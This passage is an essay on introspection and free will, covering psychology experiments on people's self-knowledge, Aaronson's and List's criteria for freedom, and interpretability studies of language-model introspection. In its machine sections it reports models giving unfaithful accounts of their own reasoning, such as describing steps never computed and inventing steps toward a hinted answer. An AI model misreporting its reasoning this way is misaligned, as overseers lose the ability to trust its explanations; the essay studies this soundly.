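Some famous evidence for unconscious influence has held up much less well than the stocking study. In the 1990s John Bargh and colleagues reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after working with words associated with old age, without realising that the words had affected them. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) counts 12 studies of this effect by 2012, which together were consistent with anything from a very large effect to a slightly negative one. Since then, independent researchers who published their plans in advance have mostly failed to find the effect.

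These failures count against the idea that trivial cues constantly steer people without their knowledge. They don't undermine the evidence from choice blindness or split-brain cases, which doesn't depend on slight differences between groups. Carlson (2023), in *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*, writes that scientists' doubts about introspection are "often cited, but less often tested". Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues, in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, likewise point out that researchers often assume people are unaware of their biases but have seldom checked.

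### People who could say how they had chosen

The best recent evidence in favour of introspection comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, by Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025). Participants made 100 choices, each between two rental homes. Each home came with a table of nine features, such as its size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. In another version, people chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer of one they had picked.

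The researchers assumed that people give each feature a weight and choose the option with the higher total value:

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

Here *x* is how well the option scores on a feature, and *w* is how much the person cares about that feature. Suppose a woman gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.715 to her. One that scores 0.4 for size and 1.0 for its kitchen is worth 0.50, so she takes the larger home. After 100 such choices, a computer can estimate her weights from the choices alone and identify whether she was probably using a shortcut, such as looking only at the most important feature. Only about 40% of participants used the full calculation.

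People then reported how much they had cared about each feature. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the computer's estimates was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Excluding participants who had an easy task because they had used only one feature, the correlations were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Between 35% and 47% of people correctly identified the combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

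Morris and colleagues then ran a stricter version of Nisbett and Wilson's test. They showed each onlooker all the choices one participant had made, and paid onlookers more for accurate answers. The onlookers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the participants' own. So the participants knew something about their choices that onlookers couldn't work out from seeing them, even when paid for accuracy.

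Experts had expected a lower correlation. The researchers described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, the highest prediction. Senior faculty were the furthest off, with an average prediction of 0.32.

Participants may have had an advantage besides introspection, because they could remember what they had wanted from homes in the past and the onlookers couldn't. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains much, since people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate, but they accept that they haven't ruled it out. The task may also have made introspection unusually easy. The features were in a table, participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and the instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing.

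People's accuracy in reporting the causes of their own actions ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Those who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others, so people's confidence in their self-knowledge seems to be a poor guide to its accuracy.

These results are compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment. Morris and colleagues asked about features that people knew they were comparing, while Nisbett and Wilson asked about an influence that seemed too silly to matter. People may know precisely how much they care about the size of a home without knowing that they also tend to favour whichever home they saw last. The 2025 study also did not examine why people care about size, which could depend on their upbringing, their genes or an advertisement they have forgotten.

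### Why people think they are freer than their friends

People also trust their own introspection more than other people's, a misplaced confidence that psychologists call the introspection illusion. The psychologist Emily Pronin's explanation is that we judge others by what we see them do, but ourselves by what we think and feel (summarised in Medical Xpress, 2010).

*People believe they have more free will than others* (Pronin and Kugler, 2010) reports four experiments on how people see their own freedom compared with other people's. Participants rated their own pasts and futures as less predictable than their peers', and thought that more paths, both good and bad, were open to them. They also thought their own behaviour depended more on intentions and desires, and other people's more on things like personality and history. Pronin and Kugler suggest, in a passage quoted by Bownds (2011)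 in a piece with the same title, that relying on our own introspections and ignoring other people's may leave us "uniquely convinced of our own free will".

If Ted and his roommate each think they are less predictable than the other, at least one of them is wrong. The mistake would be easy to make, because Ted knows how long he hesitated before getting up for a beer, while his roommate sees only that he gets one every Saturday.

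People do rate their friends as more predictable than themselves, but the difference is smaller than it first appeared. Chandrashekar, Permut and colleagues (2024), in *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?*, repeated the first experiment three times with 1,031 people in total. In the original, someone rating a friend would have given a higher predictability score than someone rating themselves about 78% of the time. In the combined replications, this was about 60%, where 50% would mean no difference.

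The difference disappeared when the same people rated both themselves and a friend. The 434 people who did this gave both an average of 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 7. People who think only about a friend seem to forget that the friend deliberates too, and to correct themselves when something reminds them. A desire to feel superior seems a less likely explanation, because the difference would probably have persisted when people compared themselves directly with a friend.

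Chandrashekar and colleagues doubt that these ratings measure belief in free will. The usual questionnaires about free will don't mention unpredictability, and someone may call her future unpredictable just because she doesn't know whom she will marry. So although the experiment suggests that feeling unpredictable is poor evidence of being unpredictable, it doesn't show that ordinary people share Aaronson's view that freedom requires unpredictability.

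### From mistaken reasons to undetermined choices

Suppose Ted says that nothing determined his decision to get up, and that he knows this because he looked for a cause and found none. The strength of his report as evidence depends on how often he would notice a determining cause if there were one. Assume for simplicity that he never imagines causes that aren't there. If he would notice 90% of determining causes, finding none multiplies the odds that his decision was undetermined by 1/0.1, or ten. If he would notice only 10%, finding none multiplies the odds by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

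The experiments suggest that the second figure is closer for the causes that matter here. People can be good at reporting how much they cared about the features in front of them, but a determining cause would include everything that made them care, down to the state of their neurons. Nobody in these experiments could report that. The shoppers didn't notice the effect of position, and this felt to them the same as there being no effect. This gives some experimental support to Pereboom's claim that hidden causes wouldn't change how choosing feels.

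These findings don't show that hidden causes determine people's choices. In the stocking experiment, position made some choices more likely, but a few people still took the pair on the far left. A libertarian about free will can accept every result in this literature and hold that the influences people miss only shift the odds. But she can't use people's failure to notice a determining cause as good evidence that there was none.

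Wegner drew a more radical conclusion, that unconscious processes cause both our actions and the thoughts that seem to cause them. His experiments show at most that people can feel they caused something when they didn't, which doesn't mean that thoughts never cause actions. Wegner thought that the apparent and real causes of an action probably correspond some of the time. Aarts, who ran similar experiments, says only that the feeling of authorship can "sometimes be illusory".

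Researchers could show that conscious thought has no effect on action only by finding that people act the same way whatever they consciously think. The shoppers' failure to notice one influence on their choice isn't evidence of that. Morris's study removes one reason for believing that conscious thought has no effect, the claim that people's accounts of their choices are nearly all invented. But it doesn't prove that conscious thought affects action, because people might accurately report weights that unconscious processes had applied.

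*Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* observes that people take experiments like Wegner's to threaten free will largely because the experiments suggest that the experience of acting is sometimes an illusion. A compatibilist can accept this and still believe in free will, which on this view depends on whether people's reasons guide their actions. Ruth can return a wallet because she cares about its owner and still give a muddled account of why she did it.

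But being wrong about one's reasons can make a person less free in a way that compatibilists should care about. Nisbett and Wilson point out that if people knew an item's position or a first impression was affecting their judgment, they would try to correct for it. Suppose an employer sincerely believes she hires on ability, but she gives better marks to good-looking applicants. She can't resist an influence she doesn't know about. If a colleague shows her the pattern in her decisions, she can ask for applications without photographs.

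## What exactly copyable machines show about both tests

Psychologists had to infer why people chose a particular pair of stockings because they couldn't observe the choice happening in anyone's head. Researchers can inspect and alter the internal state of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. They can also copy the model and run it again. This makes language models a useful check on both Aaronson's criterion and introspection.

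### Why a digital program is mechanistic

A language model uses billions of fixed numbers, called weights, to calculate the probability of each possible next word. A random-number generator then picks a word using those probabilities, the program adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again.

Suppose Ted asks a model what to drink. The model gives "Cold" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and, if it picks "Cold", gives "beer" a probability of 0.5 as the second. The reply "Cold beer" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A forecaster with a copy of the weights can calculate this for any reply before the model produces it. Unlike someone who estimates Nora's odds by counting her drinks, this forecaster has the exact odds, so the variation distance is 0 however long the conversation lasts.

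She can often predict the exact words. Programs commonly get their "random" numbers from a formula, and anyone who knows its starting number, called the seed, can work out the rest. If the numbers came from a radioactive source instead, she would know only the odds, which is all Aaronson's definition requires.

Someone who only chats with the model can't do any of this, and companies keep the weights of many models secret, but neither fact matters to a criterion about what physics allows. A program that browses the web will react to news that nobody foresaw, but Aaronson's predictor receives the news too. The forecaster may have no quicker method than running her copy, but she can get the answer first by running it on a slightly faster computer.

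### Programs that anyone can rewind

In his 2024 talk, Aaronson said he had never wanted to frame a picture or poem he had made with AI, because he could get a thousand others just as good by refreshing the page. He said AI never really commits to anything because it is "rewindable and repeatable and reproducible". If some human decisions depend on unknown quantum states, nobody can rewind people in this way.

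He admitted that he was being "completely unfair to AIs". A program might change the course of music as the Beatles did, if everyone agreed not to look at the 10,000 other songs it could have written. He still expects people to value human work more because each person makes only one set of choices.

He may be right about what people will value, but scarcity and freedom are different things. If an engineer runs a program once, prints its poem, and destroys the weights and the seed, the poem becomes as irreplaceable as a painting. The program was still mechanistic, because a forecaster could have copied it before it ran.

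Being a machine also doesn't settle whether something is free in Aaronson's sense. Aaronson mentions AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that people should perhaps build powerful AI only on noisy analog hardware, so that it couldn't easily copy itself. Such a machine would be free in this sense only if nobody could learn the probabilities that govern its noise.

A researcher can also rewind a program and run it again, which nobody can do with Ted. If she restores its entire state, including the random seed, it gives the same answer every time, but it may give a different one if she changes only the seed. So whether the program "could have answered differently" depends on how much of its state she holds fixed.

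### The case for free will in language-model agents

In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) argues that some agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to act already have what he calls functional free will. His two examples, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, are Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional drone. Martela thinks both act towards goals, have genuine alternatives and control what they do. In an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he says that having alternatives doesn't require escaping cause and effect.

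The three conditions come from Christian List. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), he says that a mental state controls an action if the agent wouldn't have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in slightly different circumstances. Suppose Voyager collects wood because its goal is to make a pickaxe. Without that goal it would have done something else, and with the goal it would have collected wood even if the nearest tree had been further away. On alternatives, List draws the same distinction between levels as he does for people, so Voyager can have several options as an agent even if its code allows only one next step.

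List argues that a chess program is not free merely because it compares possible moves and picks the best. He says we can explain the program equally well as a rule that turns each position into a move, so there is no need to call it an agent. He would call a program free only if treating it as an agent explained its behaviour better than anything else, for instance because it was too complicated to explain any other way in practice.

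But then Voyager could lose its free will when engineers got better at explaining it. List's partial answer is that a good explanation can be evidence of a capacity without being the capacity itself, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. If so, he still needs to say what capacity the chess program lacks.

Another objection is that these programs act only when somebody prompts them. List answers by comparing them to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for a while, and by imagining a drone that patrols a coast for months and decides how to respond to threats. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which isn't a reply to Martela, makes a distinction that is harder to answer, between functional agency, which it describes as autonomy over means, and the stronger ability to generate one's own ends. Voyager didn't decide to play Minecraft, though it may decide to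 make a pickaxe while playing. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, likewise wants to call something an agent only if things can be "up to" it.

### One machine, two verdicts

| System | Aaronson's criterion | List's three conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Mechanistic | Not free |
| Chess program | Mechanistic | Not free |
| Voyager | Mechanistic | Free, according to Martela |
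| Person | Unknown | Free |

Aaronson and Martela can agree on every fact about Voyager, including that an engineer could copy it exactly and that its goals guide what it does. They reach different verdicts because they mean different things by freedom. For Aaronson, being able to predict everything a system does counts against its freedom. But The Debrief's *Does 'Minecraft' Have Free Will?* quotes Martela as saying that we have to assume these agents have free will in order to understand and predict them.

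Each definition has an awkward consequence. Aaronson's denies freedom to every digital program, however well it reasons. List's seems to overlook manipulation. Suppose an engineer edits Voyager's memory so that it wants to dig a tunnel instead of making a pickaxe. It still has a goal, alternatives and control over its actions, so it still passes List's test. Yet most people who read about Jill, the voter in the scanning cap, said she wasn't free when scientists altered her decisions. List allows that his conditions may need fine-tuning, and it would be sensible to add one about where goals come from. That would also make it harder for programs to pass, because engineers shape their goals in training.

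### A model that described the wrong method of addition

To find out whether a program can report its own workings, researchers have to compare its reports with what it does, because copying it doesn't settle the question. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum at about 92, while another computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

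Schools teach addition that way, but the researchers had found the model using a different method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but learned to do them without that guidance. This fits the pattern Nisbett and Wilson described, since an onlooker who knew nothing about the model would have given the same explanation.

The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so it could have missed something. But Kantamneni and Tegmark report in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three other models use a similarly unfamiliar method, representing numbers as points on a helix and adding by manipulating the helix.

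The model's explanations were sometimes right. When it needed the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was working from the square root of 64, and the trace confirmed this. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it described a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had done one. Given a hint about the answer, it worked backwards and made up steps that led to the suggested answer.

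### Placing a concept inside a model

Anthropic also tested whether models can detect a change that researchers make to their internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, worked with activations, the numbers a model calculates as it processes text. The experiment had three steps:

1. Record the activations when someone asks the model about a word such as "bread", and subtract the average for other words. The result is a pattern that stands for bread.
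2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into it, and that they will do so on some trials.
3. Add the pattern to the activations and ask whether the model detects an injected thought.

A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said that it noticed something before mentioning the word, and named the concept correctly. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making it agreeable. When it failed, its answer often still showed the concept's influence. For example, after an injection of "ocean", it denied noticing anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

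At these rates, a correct report is strong evidence that researchers injected the concept, but the lack of a report is only weak evidence that they didn't. If they inject a concept on half the trials and the model doesn't report it, there is still a 44% chance (0.4/0.9) that they injected one. For the same reason, Ted's failure to notice a cause of his decision is only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

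In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply. When asked about it, the model answered that the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activations, its answer was that the word was intentional. This resembles Wegner's "I Spy" study, in which students rated a cursor's stop as more intentional if they had heard the matching word just beforehand. The model's answer depended on something about its earlier state, which Lindsey altered to produce a false answer.

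*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined how Gemma3-27B, an openly available model, detects injections. Some of its internal features respond to many kinds of disturbance, and these switch off other features that produce the answer "no" by default. Before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the model output "yes" about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection. In a trained version, removing the tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. So a model's failure to report a state doesn't show that the model lacks information about that state.

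It is less clear what the models are detecting. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model, in its instructions, that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had seemed good at detecting injections often reported an injection on these trials too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, one model did little better than chance, and the other mostly answered that nothing had happened. The researchers conclude that the models may only detect that something is unusual. They didn't test Claude, and they accept that training could probably teach models to distinguish injections from manipulated text.

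A model can fail to report an internal state that affects its behaviour. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) gave a model an internal state representing pain, which changed how it behaved. Training could teach the model to name the state without error. But none of the paper's methods got the untrained model to report it more often than in control conditions, apart from one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

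### Whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider does

Nisbett and Wilson compared people's explanations with onlookers' guesses. Researchers can make the same comparison with machines by training one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first from the same records. Felix Binder and colleagues did this and found that the first model made the better predictions, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the overall evidence as mixed.

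*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that such an advantage might arise just because models differ in their training and built-in tendencies, so each resembles itself more than it resembles the others. In the study, researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than other models' answers matched those probabilities.

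Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, tested whether four models could report their "temperature", a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. The models nearly always said the setting was high after writing a sentence that was meant to be "crazy" and low after writing a factual one, whatever the setting really was. They did no better than guessing, and were no more accurate about themselves than about each other. The test was hard because the setting takes effect only after the model has calculated its probabilities, so the model's only evidence is the words it has already produced.

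The best evidence for self-knowledge in ordinary explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to make judgments, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted what each would say about a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

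gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 78%, for example, the gain is 0.08/0.30, or about 27%. Across the 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain was between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

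But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die and swerving into four women. It refused to swerve and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own answers and each other's. It found no advantage for self-knowledge, since each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This is compatible with the result from Mayne and colleagues, who tested explanations from mostly larger models without special training. Their result could also arise partly because a model that states a principle may tend to follow it in the next case, even if the principle didn't produce its first answer.

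Singh and colleagues describe a study by Plunkett and colleagues that closely parallels the research on people choosing homes. Morris and colleagues had to estimate the weight each person gave to size or kitchens, whereas Plunkett's team could choose the weights at random and train them into a model. The model's reports of those weights were accurate, although they may have come from stored facts about itself rather than from observing its choices as it made them.

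### What carries over to people

Researchers can set a specific representation in a machine and then ask the machine about it, which *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes they can't do with a person's brain. They therefore know the right answer in a way that Nisbett and Wilson never did. The addition example shows that a system can do one thing and fluently describe another without intending to deceive, so fluency doesn't guarantee that a person's explanation is true.

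We can't infer how often people misdescribe their own reasoning from how often Claude does. Most children who say they carried the 1 did carry it, because they learned the method and the description together. Claude picked up the description from people who used the method, but did the sum differently. People also borrow explanations from one another, as Nisbett and Wilson thought, but they have other ways of learning about themselves too.

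A language model might well say that it could have chosen otherwise, because many people have written this about themselves. We would expect it to say this whether or not it was true, so the statement is almost no evidence that the model is free. Human reports of feeling free can't all be imitations, because somebody must have described the feeling first.

Machines can show more directly why introspection might miss the difference between a determined choice and an undetermined one. Suppose an engineer replaces a model's random-number formula with a radioactive source that happens to produce the same numbers. The numbers are now undetermined, but every calculation in the model is the same, so the model will give the same answer when asked whether its choice was determined, however good its introspection is.

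Ted would be in the same position if chance affected his brain only through its results, such as whether a particular channel opened. A libertarian can reply that a free choice is something Ted does, unlike a random number delivered to a program. She would still have to explain how Ted could tell, when he got up for his beer, that he was making such a choice.
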